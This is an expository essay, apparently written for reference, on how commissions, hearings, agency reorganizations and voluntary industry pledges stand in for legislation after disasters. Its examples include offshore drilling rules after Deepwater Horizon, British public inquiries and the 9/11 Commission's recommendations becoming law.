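# Commissions, agency reorganizations and voluntary industry bodies as substitutes for legislation

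## What counts as a substitute for legislation, and how to judge one

After a disaster, a legislature can pass a law that imposes new duties on the companies or agencies involved. Governments often appoint a commission, hold hearings or reorganize the agency in charge before legislating, or instead of it. The industry may also set up a safety body or make a public pledge. Such a measure is a substitute for legislation if it signals action but creates no new legally enforceable duty. The term describes only the measure's legal form, and a well-run industry inspectorate could easily do more for safety than a vague statute.

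Two regulators show why it matters whether a reform is made by order or by statute. In May 2010, a month after the blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, the US Interior Secretary ordered the breakup of the agency that both regulated offshore drilling and collected revenue from it. The final version of that order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management* (2011), gave leasing and safety enforcement to separate bureaus, but only until somebody amended, superseded or revoked it. In July 2026 a later secretary merged the two bureaus again through the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, which took effect at once. Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reported objections from Democrats and environmentalists that this reversed key reforms.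 After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japan established its new regulator by statute. Under the act that founded the Nuclear Regulation Authority (2012), the prime minister normally needs the consent of both houses of parliament to appoint its commissioners, and abolishing the authority would take another act.

### The four forms

A commission is a temporary body that investigates an event and recommends changes. Congress has created more than 170 of them since 1989, including some that only organize commemorations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026). Commissioners cannot implement their recommendations, and in most cases Congress does not have to respond to them. The British equivalent is the public inquiry. Its findings have no legal effect, and the official notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005* (2005) state that an inquiry may not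 rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability.

What happens afterward therefore depends on political will. Williams (2026), in *Public inquiries*, gives the example of an inquiry into abuse at Brook House, an immigration detention center at Gatwick airport. A year after the inquiry ended, its chair, Kate Eves, complained that the government had implemented 1 of her 33 recommendations. This is her own count, and Williams chose the case to illustrate a failure, so it does not show the typical rate. Legislators can also give a commission more force from the start. Five times Congress has asked a commission for a list of military bases to close or realign, and each time it had already committed itself by statute to a fast-track procedure for considering the list.

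At a hearing, a legislative committee questions witnesses, usually in public. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) distinguishes legislative hearings, which gather information for a bill, from oversight hearings on how an agency runs its programs, investigative hearings into alleged wrongdoing, and confirmation hearings for nominees. Even after a legislative hearing, the committee does not have to draft anything based on the testimony or advance a bill. Because hearings may take place before any bill exists, observers often cannot tell in the first months whether a hearing will lead to a law or be the last action taken.

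A reorganization moves powers and staff between offices, or creates a new office. A minister can do this quickly by order, and a successor can quickly undo it. It does not change companies' duties. Interior's 2026 merger order kept all existing regulations in force and expressly created no right enforceable in court. A reorganization can change how officials use the powers they already have, including how many inspectors they send and whether those inspectors answer to someone whose job is to sell leases. A reorganization by statute is itself a law, so it is not a substitute for one, but it is a useful comparison because it changes many of the same things.

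The fourth form is voluntary action by companies. They may set up an industry body that writes safety rules and perhaps checks compliance, through peer review (experts from one company inspect another) or external audit. They may instead make voluntary commitments, which are public promises that carry no legal penalty of their own. These arrangements vary widely, from an industry body with full-time inspectors and the power to expel a member to a promise in a press release.

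### Why "no new law" does not mean "no new duty"

Agency rules fall between statutes and pledges. Legislatures often pass a broad act and leave an agency to fill in the details. The agency's rules can bind companies and courts as fully as the act itself, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) explains. An agency can therefore use an old statute to impose new duties after a disaster without a vote in Congress.

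In October 2010 the offshore regulator, then halfway through its break-up and temporarily named the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE), published two binding rules on successive days without a new act of Congress. BOEMRE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010) imposed drilling safety measures that the Interior Department had recommended in May at the president's direction. The second rule, which has the same main title, made all of a voluntary safety management standard from the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, compulsory for every operator on the outer continental shelf, the federal seabed beyond state waters. An operator that ignored the standard risked citations, civil penalties and, for serious and pervasive failings, the loss of its right to operate there.

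Rules are also harder to remove than orders. According to Bowers and Sheffner (2021), in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, an agency repealing a rule must generally publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to the significant ones and publish a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. The agency must also give good reasons for the change and address any earlier factual findings that weigh against it. A court can throw out the repeal if the agency acted arbitrarily. An agency can skip the comments if it shows good cause, but courts review that too.

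Interior used both routes in the summer of 2026. It merged the two bureaus with a signature, but to ease the safety rules for exploratory drilling in Arctic waters, it had to start with a formal proposal. *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules* (Schuler, 2026) reported the proposal in August. *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements* (Anchondo, 2026) describes it as the Trump administration's second attempt to loosen those rules.

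The table compares the instruments as used in the United States. Real cases are messier than the table. For example, a company that breaks a pledge may face legal action under the general law against misleading investors.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What follows a breach | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Everyone within its terms | The penalties in the act | The legislature, with another act |
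| Agency rule | Everyone within its terms, as far as an existing statute allows | Citations, fines, loss of a license | The agency, with a new rule and reasons; a court; Congress |
| Reorganization by order | Officials of the department | Internal discipline | The next minister or president, with a new order |
| Pledge | The companies that made it, as a matter of reputation | Bad publicity, sometimes expulsion from an industry body | The company, by announcement or by quiet neglect |
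| Commission report or hearing | Nobody | Nothing | No one needs to; the government can ignore it |

### Substitute, prelude or complement

All this concerns a measure's form when it is announced, which is separate from its relation to law over the following years. The measure may remain a substitute for a statute or rule that would otherwise have come. It may turn out to be a prelude, as when a commission's recommendations become the text of an act. Or it may complement the law by doing something the law does badly or not at all.

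The petroleum institute's standard has at different times been a substitute for regulation, a prelude to it and a complement to it. For years it was a substitute, and oil companies and their associations wanted it to stay one. Most of the comments BOEMRE received on its proposal argued that safety management should stay voluntary, and many pointed out that as recently as 2003 the agency itself had judged the voluntary program to be performing well. The standard then became a prelude, because it gave the government a finished text to adopt. Since 2010 the industry's own system has been partly a complement, with private auditors checking compliance with a public duty. An arrangement classed as a substitute five years after a disaster may therefore need reclassifying five years later.

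### Six questions

Six questions help distinguish measures that change conduct from those that are mainly symbolic. A single drilling standard, before and after it became compulsory, illustrates each question.

1. Whom does it bind? Before the rule of 2010 the standard bound nobody in law. Afterward it bound every operator, and each operator also had to make sure that its contractors worked safely.
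2. Whom does it cover? Coverage means the share of the industry, or better still of the danger, that a measure reaches in practice. In 1998 operators with 98 percent of offshore production reported that they had a safety-management program. By 2006 the figure was about 60 percent. On a different count, of operators and not of production, 54 percent had one in 2009, and some of those had adopted only parts of the standard.
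3. Who checks? It may be the company itself, its peers, an external auditor or a government inspector. The 2010 rule still let operators use their own qualified staff for audits, but they had to send the results to BOEMRE. The bureau had a low opinion of the safety data that companies had been volunteering, which it called incomplete and unverified.
4. What follows a breach? For a volunteer, perhaps embarrassment. For an operator under the rule, the penalties described above.
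5. Who can undo it? Before 2010 any company could drop its program without asking anyone. Since then, lifting the duty has taken a new rule or an act of Congress.
6. What would probably have happened without it? BOEMRE's predecessor had floated a compulsory program in 2006, and the government formally proposed one in June 2009, ten months before the blowout. Some version of the rule might well have come anyway. The proposal was narrower, though, with four elements of the standard where the final rule had all thirteen. BOEMRE put the change down to comments on the proposal, and it is hard to know how much the disaster also weighed.

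### The missing comparison

What would have happened without the measure is by far the hardest of these to establish, because nobody can observe it. Accident rates change for other reasons, such as new equipment, a slump in production or managers' fear after a disaster. Major disasters are so rare that even decades of records may contain too few to show a trend. Companies that volunteer also differ from those that don't. Offshore, all the high-activity operators already had a safety-management program when BOEMRE made such programs compulsory, and the companies without one were among the smaller operations. A simple comparison of the two groups would have confused the effect of the program with the effect of company size.

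Suppose an industry has 100 plants, and 40 of them sign a safety pledge after a bad accident. In the year before the pledge, the signers had 80 accidents (2 per plant) and the other 60 plants had 300 (5 per plant). In the year after, the signers have 64 (1.6 per plant) and the others have 240 (4 per plant). The industry association can truthfully announce that accidents at signing plants have fallen by 20 percent, and that signers have 60 percent fewer accidents per plant than non-signers. These figures would be misleading as evidence that the pledge worked, because accidents at the other plants also fell by 20 percent, and the signers' accident rate was already 60 percent lower before the pledge.

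Neither figure is good evidence that the pledge worked. The plants that didn't sign also improved by 20 percent, and the signers were already 60 percent safer before they signed. The natural estimate of the pledge's effect is therefore zero. This assumes that both groups would have improved at the same rate without the pledge. If the non-signers improved because they copied the signers, the pledge did some good that the comparison doesn't measure.

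Now suppose the pledge is meant to prevent catastrophes, and each plant would otherwise have a 1 in 1,000 chance of one each year. If the pledge does nothing, the 40 signers still have a 67 percent chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe. If it halves the risk, they have an 82 percent chance. Ten clean years are therefore weak evidence that the pledge works. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely to do nothing or to halve the risk should end up only 55 percent confident that it halves the risk.

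Judging a pledge is also difficult because a law might have passed without it. In the example of everyday accidents, suppose this time that the pledge does prevent a tenth of those at the signing plants, or 6.4 a year. Suppose too that without the pledge there was a 10 percent chance of a statute that would have prevented a quarter of the accidents at all 100 plants, or 76 a year. That chance amounts to an expected 7.6 accidents prevented a year. If the pledge removed that chance by heading off the law, it did slightly more harm than good, even though it worked as its signers promised.

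Accident statistics can supply all of these quantities except the chance that a statute would have passed. Evidence for that has to come from the political record: whether a bill had sponsors and votes before the companies acted, whether its backers said they dropped it because of the pledge, and what legislatures did about similar dangers where no industry volunteered to act.

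## Why governments appoint commissions: delay, blame avoidance or learning

Ministers usually say they appoint a commission to find out what went wrong and stop it happening again. Critics tend to suspect that the minister wants to delay a decision or escape blame. Political scientists have tested parts of all three explanations, mostly on British public inquiries, and have found little support for some of the most popular claims.

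### What each explanation predicts

British politicians and journalists describe delay as "kicking the ball into the long grass". While a commission is working, ministers can say it would be wrong to act before it reports. Meanwhile, anger may fade, an election may pass, and the minister in charge may move to another job.

*If They Get It Right* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2006) reviews several ways an inquiry might help a minister avoid blame. Appointing one may suggest that the minister cannot be one of the culprits. A judge may clear the government, and the public may accept that finding from a judge when it would not accept it from a politician. An inquiry can also block investigations that ministers fear more, such as a criminal case or a parliamentary committee's hearings, because rules and conventions limit what others may do while it sits. But an independent judge may find the minister at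 fault, so a minister who mainly wants to avoid blame should appoint an inquiry only when the fault probably lies elsewhere.

According to the learning explanation, governments appoint commissions for the reason ministers give, which is to learn what went wrong. After a complicated failure, officials may not know the causes, or the public may not trust them to give an honest account, so an outside body has to investigate.

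| | Delay | Blame avoidance | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| When governments appoint one | Early, at the height of public anger | When the blame will probably fall on others, or the pressure is too great to resist | After the most serious or puzzling events, whoever is at fault |
| Who sits on it | Makes little difference | A judge or someone else with a name for independence | People who know the subject |
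| How long it takes | As long as possible | Long enough for the report to become a successor's problem | As long as the investigation needs |
| What follows | Little | Action against whomever the report blames | Changes in policy |

An inquiry's membership and length are weak evidence of why a government appointed it, because the same facts fit several motives. Judges chaired about two-thirds of the notable British inquiries between 1990 and 2005. A minister might choose a judge to borrow the court's authority, or because judges are good at weighing conflicting testimony. Recently completed British statutory inquiries took nearly five years on average, according to the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report*. That suits a minister who wants delay, but reading the documents may also take that long. Better evidence comes from which disasters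 governments agree to investigate, and from whether appointing an inquiry deflects blame or attention.

### Whether an inquiry shields the minister

In July 2004, Sulitzeanu-Kenan ran two online experiments on 474 British citizens. Participants read an invented news story in which the health department had approved a drug that proved dangerous. He based the story on Opren, an arthritis drug withdrawn in 1982 after 83 deaths.

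In the first experiment, half the readers also learned that the health minister had appointed a senior judge to investigate every aspect of the affair. This made no detectable difference to how responsible they held the minister (p = .95, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 95% of the time).

The second experiment dealt with the inquiry's findings. Each reader saw a favorable or critical verdict on the department. For half of them, the verdict came from the judge's inquiry. For the others, the same words came from a politician, either the minister (if favorable) or the leader of the opposition (if critical). Readers then rated the verdict for bias, and Sulitzeanu-Kenan converted the ratings into a ten-point credibility score.

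| Source of the verdict | Favorable to the department | Critical of the department |
|---|---|---|
| Politician's speech | 3.85 | 3.77 |
| Judge's inquiry | 4.13 | 6.22 |

Readers found the judge much more credible than a politician only when the judge criticized the government. A judge who cleared the government was barely more credible than the minister defending himself. The judge's verdict also didn't change readers' views of who was responsible any more than a politician's did.

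Sulitzeanu-Kenan saw the same pattern in the Hutton Inquiry of 2003, which examined the death of David Kelly, an adviser to the British defense ministry. Lawyers and politicians praised Lord Hutton while he took evidence, and most people expected him to criticize the government. When his report largely cleared the government, much of the press turned against him, and voting intentions hardly changed.

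The experiments used a sample that was not representative of the country and a story in which readers found the critical verdict more accurate than the favorable one (6.92 out of ten, against 5.43). An exonerating report might do better where people already think the government behaved well. Ministers' motives also can't be inferred from public reactions, because ministers may appoint inquiries to escape blame even if the tactic seldom works.

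Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2007) tested the long-grass claim in *Scything the grass*. He compared 18 British events between 1984 and 2003 that led to a public inquiry with 22 that led only to calls for one. For each event, he counted articles in two national newspapers over the following eight weeks. Coverage fell steeply in both groups, and the rates of decline did not differ significantly (p = .229).

The study also suggests why so many people believe the claim. In an earlier version of the analysis, coverage seemed to fall faster after an inquiry was announced. But ministers tend to appoint inquiries into the biggest stories, which lose the most coverage in their first few weeks whatever ministers do. When Sulitzeanu-Kenan chose comparison events with heavier early coverage, the apparent effect disappeared. People who see coverage of a huge scandal fade after an inquiry is announced can easily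 conclude that the inquiry caused the decline.

With only forty events, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Ministers may also appoint inquiries into the stories that would otherwise have lasted longest, which would hide a real effect. The results count against the idea that inquiries make the public lose interest. More importantly for laws, the study doesn't test whether inquiries postpone legislation. A minister can refuse to legislate until a report arrives in three years' time, however much the newspapers write in the meantime.

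### Which events governments investigate

British governments rarely agree to calls for an inquiry. This is hard to explain if inquiries are an easy way to buy time, but a government that wants delay can often get it by refusing one. The data behind Sulitzeanu-Kenan's *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010) include 620 issues on which somebody called for an inquiry and the government did not appoint one. Only 6.6 percent of all the issues with such calls led to an inquiry. *How government inquiries succeed* (2025), from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, notes that inquiries into the Post Office scandal and infected blood came only after several failed investigations and long campaigns by victims. In the United States, the White House at first resisted an independent inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001.

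Sulitzeanu-Kenan compared the inquiries with a random sample of the refusals, and coded how close to the government the blame lay in each case. Short-term blame avoidance, media coverage and the government's popularity all strongly influenced whether an inquiry was appointed. The short term matters because the current minister faces the pressure for an inquiry, but someone else may have to deal with the report. The political scientist Kira Pronin writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Covid-19 Public Enquiries around the World* that officials tend to appoint an inquiry when they can attribute a crisis to remote causes, or when public pressure becomes too great to ignore.

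The media's influence raises a further problem for the learning explanation. Thomas and Cooper (2020), in *Understanding issue salience, social inequality and the (non) appointment*, suggest that events become prominent when the public can relate to the victims, the failings are visible and somebody seems to deserve blame. They offer this as a research agenda, and it still needs testing. If they are right, governments will tend to overlook disasters whose victims the public cannot relate to, even when there is a lot to learn from what happened.

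The evidence from Chile is partly different. *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance* (2026) covers expert commissions there from 1990 to 2022 and uses a large database of news reports to measure critical events. Governments used commissions more when disapproval of the president was high and critical events were frequent, but less when events were severe or sustained. The study's explanation is that handing authority to experts in a grave crisis may be riskier than keeping it.

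This fits poorly with the learning explanation, which predicts the most commissions after the worst events. It is also in some tension with the British finding that heavy coverage matters, since severe events usually get a lot of coverage, though the two are not the same. The British model also examines decisions about particular controversies, whereas the Chilean one relates the use of commissions to political conditions over time. Both support the view that ministers weigh the political risk of an appointment, but they don't show that the same kind of crisis leads ministers to appoint a commission everywhere.

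In the Nordic countries a commission is often a routine part of making policy. Norwegian and Danish governments appointed more than 2,000 between 1971 and 2017. Minority governments, coalitions and left-leaning governments appointed more of them, although the pattern differed somewhat between the two countries. The number of commissions was practically unrelated to the number of laws passed in Denmark (a correlation of −.05) and only modestly related in Norway (.25), so legislative workload explains little of their use.

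Bargaining is a plausible reason, because a minority or coalition government needs the agreement of other parties. *The Swedish Commissions of Inquiry 1990‒2016*, by Dahlström, Lundberg and Pronin, reports that the government in neighboring Sweden typically appoints a commission before a major bill, with members from the opposition, universities, interest groups and business. These members have often negotiated compromises. Such commissions normally precede legislation, so the high Nordic numbers are a poor measure of how often governments investigate their own failures.

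Many governments faced the same crisis during Covid, so their use of inquiries can be compared. In *How many democratic countries have conducted COVID-19 public inquiries?*, Bardosh, Lacour and colleagues (2025) searched for national inquiries in 78 democracies from 2020 to 2024 and found 32, in 25 countries. Only 14 were public inquiries in the strict sense. Another 15 were parliamentary committees, which opposition parties can sometimes start against the government's wishes.

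Most governments that investigated started early. Of the 31 inquiries with a known starting date, 24 began in 2020 or 2021. Of all the inquiries, 78 percent had broad terms of reference. Public inquiries took 16.7 months on average, though the British one was due to last five and a half years. Scandinavian governments, which use commissions routinely, were the first to appoint them. Canada has a strong tradition of public inquiries but held no national one.

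Rich countries, strong democracies and countries with firm checks on the executive were more likely to hold an inquiry, and countries with power concentrated in a president were less likely to. These traits overlap so much that the survey cannot show which one matters. When Bardosh and colleagues added the political measures one at a time to a model that already included national income, none improved it at the usual 5 percent significance level. The measures became significant only after the researchers removed the part of the income figures that politics could explain. The survey does show that most democracies never held a national inquiry into one of the largest crises in decades, which is consistent with governments being reluctant to expose their own decisions but not with a simple desire to learn.

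### What commissions change

Many political scientists have concluded that governments learn little from inquiries. Stark (2019), in *Policy learning and the public inquiry*, objects that this view rests largely on secondary sources and anecdote. He interviewed 100 people about four inquiries, which examined the 2003 SARS outbreak in Canada, the 2007 floods in Britain, the 2009 bushfires in Victoria, Australia, and the earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. He chose these inquiries partly because similar crises later tested their reforms.

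In all four cases he found new tools that people traced to the inquiry. The British flood review led to a Flood Forecasting Centre, which put hydrologists and meteorologists in one team. Officials, emergency services and outside groups credited it with better warnings in the floods of 2013–14. In Victoria the main gain was a better bushfire warning system. When fires destroyed 116 houses around Wye River in 2015, the authorities evacuated the area and nobody died. New Zealand adopted standard methods for inspecting buildings after an earthquake, and inspectors used them in Wellington in 2016. Ontario replaced the paper notes officials had used to track SARS patients, and had much better disease surveillance by the 2009 flu pandemic.

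Three of the inquiries also clarified who was in charge. After the SARS inquiry, for instance, Ontario amended its public health legislation to give its chief medical officer more power and independence. The inquiry therefore preceded legislation as well as leading to administrative reform.

The evidence is good on what changed and weaker on how much it helped. Most of Stark's interviewees had worked on an inquiry or had to carry out its recommendations, so they had some reason to think well of the results, although outside experts often agreed with them. No two floods or fires are alike, there was no comparable place without an inquiry, and governments might have made some of the changes anyway. All four inquiries followed natural hazards or disease, where blame may be easier to deal with than after a scandal inside a ministry.

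Stark found far fewer changes in the goals and values behind policy. Inquiry staff favored practical recommendations because officials would find them hard to refuse. The British flood review costed its proposals and supplied a guide to carrying them out. A former farming union official told Stark that if the review had taken on climate change, the argument would have overshadowed the practical advice. Inquiries may have to leave out their most contentious recommendations to get the others adopted.

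Paul 't Hart, a Dutch scholar of crisis management, thinks the choice of commissioners matters a great deal. Donaldson (2016), in *Paul 't Hart on why royal commissions fall short on policy learning*, reports his argument that inquiries led by judges and lawyers search exhaustively for culprits, then produce long lists of recommendations fitted to the last failure. Departments set up a working party for each recommendation and tick them off, he says, without asking whether the whole list makes sense or is worth its cost. He prefers panels of experts, who spend less time on guilt and more on what research already shows about similar failures.

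Stark's cases support this only in part. Public managers ran the British flood review, much as 't Hart would like, but the New Zealand inquiry was a largely judicial royal commission with added engineering expertise, and it also produced useful tools. Four cases are too few to settle which format is better, but they show that an inquiry chaired by a judge can still lead to learning.

### How many recommendations governments carry out

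Britain has no reliable figure for the overall share of inquiry recommendations that governments adopt, because nobody has consistently kept count. Williams explains that the Inquiries Act does not require the government to respond to recommendations or to explain why it rejects them. The figures that circulate often measure something else, such as parliamentary follow-up. IFSEC Global, a trade outlet for the fire and security industry, reported in 2017 that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only 6 of 68 inquiries since 1990, but this does not directly show how many recommendations governments adopted.

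The partial evidence on implementation is mostly discouraging. Williams describes an 850-page table of past health recommendations, few of them marked as implemented, that was compiled for the inquiry into the murders of babies at the Countess of Chester Hospital. In Northern Ireland, public auditors used their right of entry to departments to check progress. According to Civil Service World's *A better inquiries system is needed to deliver lasting change*, one of their biggest difficulties was getting past departments' assessments of their own work to the evidence. Any implementation rate based on departments' own reports is therefore likely to be too high.

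In a December 2025 letter summarized by Beyond the Vote (2025), two British ministers conceded that governments had too often accepted recommendations and then failed to implement them. They had set up an online database to track progress, but acknowledged that this was not enough. In March 2026 a Commons committee began examining what had happened to the infected blood inquiry's recommendations (House of Commons, *Inquiry into the Recommendations of the Infected Blood Inquiry*, 2026).

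Some inquiries lead to change and others do not. The Institute for Government's *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change* credits the inquiry into the 1996 Dunblane school shooting with leading Parliament to pass strong gun controls. It also notes that an inquiry into the 1987 fire at King's Cross underground station recommended better radio communication between transport and emergency workers, but this had still not happened when suicide bombers attacked London's transport system in 2005.

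Such examples are a biased sample because a neglected recommendation becomes famous when a second disaster exposes the neglect, while one that prevents a disaster leaves no event to report. They show that neglecting recommendations can do serious harm, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

### Why motive is a poor guide to the result

A minister who appoints a commission to escape blame loses much of the control over its findings. Hutton refused to show ministers drafts of his report, and much of the press expected the report to damage them. Sweden appointed its Covid commission in June 2020, and the commission's first report sharply criticized the government for failing to protect the elderly. Pronin notes that some policy changes followed.

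The wish to avoid blame can also lead ministers to carry out reforms. If the report faults a company or a local authority, the minister may lose little by accepting its advice. Ignoring a danger that a published report has identified is also risky, because the next accident will look like the minister's fault. 't Hart goes further, saying that governments find it politically impossible not to accept recommendations wholesale. The British record suggests that accepting recommendations is easier than carrying them out. Officials do that work over several years, and they may do it well or badly whatever the minister originally wanted.

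Commissions appointed with good intentions can also fail. Norway's Covid commission carefully documented harms ranging from sailors stranded on ships to damage to schoolchildren's mental health, but Pronin judged its recommendations broad and vague, with no path to implementation. In *Left on the shelf*, Stark (2020) compared inquiries in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain to test the common belief that recommendations fail because elites work to undermine them. He found several other explanations.

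Motive probably matters most when ministers decide whether to investigate and what the commission may examine. After that, much depends on what kind of action the recommendations need. An agency can often set up a forecasting center or rewrite an inspection manual under its existing powers, but new duties on companies usually require a rule or a statute. The inquiry into the fire that killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower, a London apartment block, published its final report in September 2024. Twenty months later, the UK Government gave a timetable for each recommendation in its *Progress report May 2026* (2026), but warned that many dates depended on consultation and on finding parliamentary time for legislation.

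## The 9/11 Commission: how recommendations became law

The commission that investigated the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 published its report in July 2004. Less than five months later, Congress passed an act based on the commission's main proposal, a Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to oversee the country's spy agencies. Commissions seldom affect legislation so quickly or so directly. But Congress made the post weaker than the commission had proposed and mostly ignored the commission's advice about congressional committees.

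### From resistance to two acts

Congress first investigated the attacks itself, through a joint inquiry by the House and Senate intelligence committees. The inquiry found important failings. But its members split by party over who was to blame and couldn't agree on remedies, as Jordan Tama, a political scientist who studies commissions, recounts in Good Authority's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*.

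The George W. Bush administration dropped its opposition to an independent commission in September 2002. Tim Roemer, then a Democratic congressman, recalls in Just Security's *Lessons from the 9/11 Commission* that he and the Republican senator John McCain wrote the legislation to create one. The legislation became law that November.

The statute divided the ten seats equally between the parties. The commission could compel testimony, but a subpoena needed either six votes or the agreement of the chair and vice chair, so neither party could issue one alone. The chair was Thomas Kean, a former Republican governor of New Jersey, and the vice chair was Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman from Indiana.

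The commission's report made 41 recommendations. *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Tama, 2011) reports that Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees at first opposed the plan for a new intelligence director and a national counterterrorism center, but strong public support overcame their opposition. The Senate passed a bill within eleven weeks of the report.

The bill met more resistance in the House. Duncan Hunter, the Republican chair of its Armed Services Committee, objected that the director would have too much authority over spy satellites that send information to troops in the field. According to PBS News Hour's *Congress Passes Sweeping Intelligence Reform* (2004), negotiators reached a compromise to address concerns about the military chain of command. They also dropped immigration measures that the House had approved, which angered several Republicans.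 The Washington Times (2004) reported that Republicans cast 67 of the 75 votes against the final bill, although 152 Republicans voted for it.

In November 2006 the Democrats won control of Congress, and House leaders put the commission's remaining recommendations into their first bill. The resulting Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act of 2007 tied homeland security grants more closely to risk. It also made a civil liberties board independent of the White House and required the government to publish the total intelligence budget.

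| Vote | Date | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, first version of the 2004 act | October 6, 2004 | 96 | 2 |
| House, final text of the 2004 act | December 7, 2004 | 336 | 75 |
| Senate, final text of the 2004 act | December 8, 2004 | 89 | 2 |
| Senate, final text of the 2007 act | July 26, 2007 | 85 | 8 |
| House, final text of the 2007 act | July 27, 2007 | 371 | 40 |

### How the commission won support

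All ten commissioners signed the report. Al Felzenberg, the commission's spokesman, told The Christian Science Monitor (*A 9/11 Commission for Jan. 6*) that observers had predicted either deadlock or a report too watered down to be worth much. Giving the two parties equal numbers of seats helped the commissioners agree, because neither party could produce a majority report on its own.

Kean and Hamilton also worked to prevent a split. *Bipartisan Investigations* (Kojm and Klein, 2017) describes how the two men hired one nonpartisan staff for the whole commission, appeared in public together and encouraged other members to go on television in bipartisan pairs. The commissioners established the facts before they discussed recommendations. They also declined to judge whether Bush or his predecessor, Bill Clinton, was more to blame. Critics complained that this allowed one administration or the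 other to escape blame. Kojm, the commission's deputy director, and Klein, who worked for its successor body, think the report could not have been unanimous otherwise.

The main proposals were also easy to turn into a bill. A law can create a director or a counterterrorism center, but it can't improve relations with Saudi Arabia, another subject of the report. The idea of a national intelligence director went back at least to a 1971 government review, and Hamilton had endorsed it before the commission began work. The commission added the backing of both parties.

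A later body, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, took drafting much further. Congress created it to study cybersecurity, and it turned 54 of its 82 recommendations into more than 250 pages of legislative text. Nine months after its report in March 2020, Congress put 22 of the commission's provisions into the annual defense act. *Recipe for Success* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), gives the drafting much of the credit, but also notes that members of Congress sat on the commission and could press for its proposals in their own committees. FDD is a think tank that houses the commission's successor project, so it has an interest in the commission's reputation.

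The 9/11 report came out a little over three months before a presidential election, and both Bush and his opponent, John Kerry, promised to carry out its recommendations. The election explains those promises better than it explains the final votes, which Congress held five weeks after election day. The immediate electoral pressure had gone by then, but Bush had publicly committed himself to a bill that many House Republicans disliked.

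Relatives of the victims had organized to demand an inquiry and later lobbied for the bill, though Kojm and Klein recall considerable early skepticism of the commission among them. Public hearings helped win over the families and the wider public. At one in April 2004, Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, confirmed the title of an intelligence briefing from the summer before the attacks, which warned that Osama bin Laden was determined to strike inside the United States. The Daily Beast's *Can a Jan. 6 Commission Work as Well as the 9/11 Panel* calls this the most explosive moment of the hearings. By the time the report appeared, 70 percent of the public said they were following the commission's work closely. Members of Congress could hardly dismiss bereaved relatives as partisans, but nobody has separated the families' influence from that of the hearings or the attack itself.

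The commission closed on August 21, 2004, before either chamber had voted on a bill, but its members continued as a private group, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project. Government Executive's *Bureaucracy hinders 9/11 commission recommendations* (2006) describes Kean and Hamilton running it with a tiny staff from an office in Washington. Most commissions, by contrast, have nobody to lobby for their reports during the months when a bill is most likely to stall.

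### The commissioners' own grades

In its last major work, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project graded the government's progress on all 41 recommendations. Its *Final Report on 9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2005) came out on December 5, a year after the first act passed.

| Grade | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A− | 1 | Action against terrorist financing |
| B+, B or B− | 12 | Director of National Intelligence; National Counterterrorism Center |
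| C+, C or C− | 9 | A national security workforce at the FBI |
| D | 12 | Information sharing across government; Congress's oversight of intelligence |
| F | 5 | Radio spectrum for emergency services; grants based on risk; a public intelligence budget |
| Incomplete | 2 | New missions for the CIA director |

Thirteen recommendations got a B− or better, and 17 got a D or an F. New offices tended to do better than changes in how agencies behaved. The director and the counterterrorism center each got a B, but information sharing between agencies, which was much of the reason for creating them, got a D. The civil liberties board also got a D. A year after Congress provided for it by statute, it had no staff or office and had never met.

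The next day, Richard Falkenrath, who had worked on homeland security in the Bush White House, called the exercise superficial and asked whether the grades measured real progress or only loyalty to the commission's advice (Falkenrath 2005, *9/11 Commission*). He pointed out that the commissioners could no longer demand classified documents or sworn testimony, so they had little basis for grading the inner workings of the FBI. That objection is fair for the FBI grade, but it matters much less for the failing grades that depended on public facts, such as whether Congress had changed the formula for grants.

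Kojm, who ran the Public Discourse Project, wrote with Klein in 2017 that the government ultimately adopted almost all the recommendations. This seems to conflict with the grades. Part of the difference is that the 2007 act dealt with several of the failures after the grades were given. The rest probably depends on what counts as adoption, because a government can adopt a recommendation by passing a law and still carry it out badly.

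### What Congress would not change

The most important proposal that Congress did not adopt was to consolidate its own oversight of intelligence and homeland security. The commissioners wanted either one joint intelligence committee or a single committee in each chamber that would both oversee the agencies and control their money. They also wanted one main committee in each chamber for homeland security. By December 2005 the House and Senate had set up some oversight subcommittees and new homeland security committees. But the armed services committees and the defense spending subcommittees still had enough power to undermine the intelligence committees, and the homeland security secretary still answered to too many committees.

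The obvious explanation is that the members who would have had to approve the change, including those on Hunter's committee, would have lost power by it. Creating a director took some authority from the Pentagon and the agencies, but taking budgets away from a committee deprives its members of influence that they use every year. Each chamber also makes its own rules, so a president who has promised to carry out a report can't impose this part of it. And voters who notice a new intelligence chief are unlikely to follow a dispute over committee jurisdiction.

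The secret intelligence budget was part of the same problem, because Congress could not easily pass a separate intelligence spending bill while that budget was hidden inside the defense budget. The 2007 act made the total public but left the defense spending subcommittees in control of the money.

### Whether haste produced a weak director

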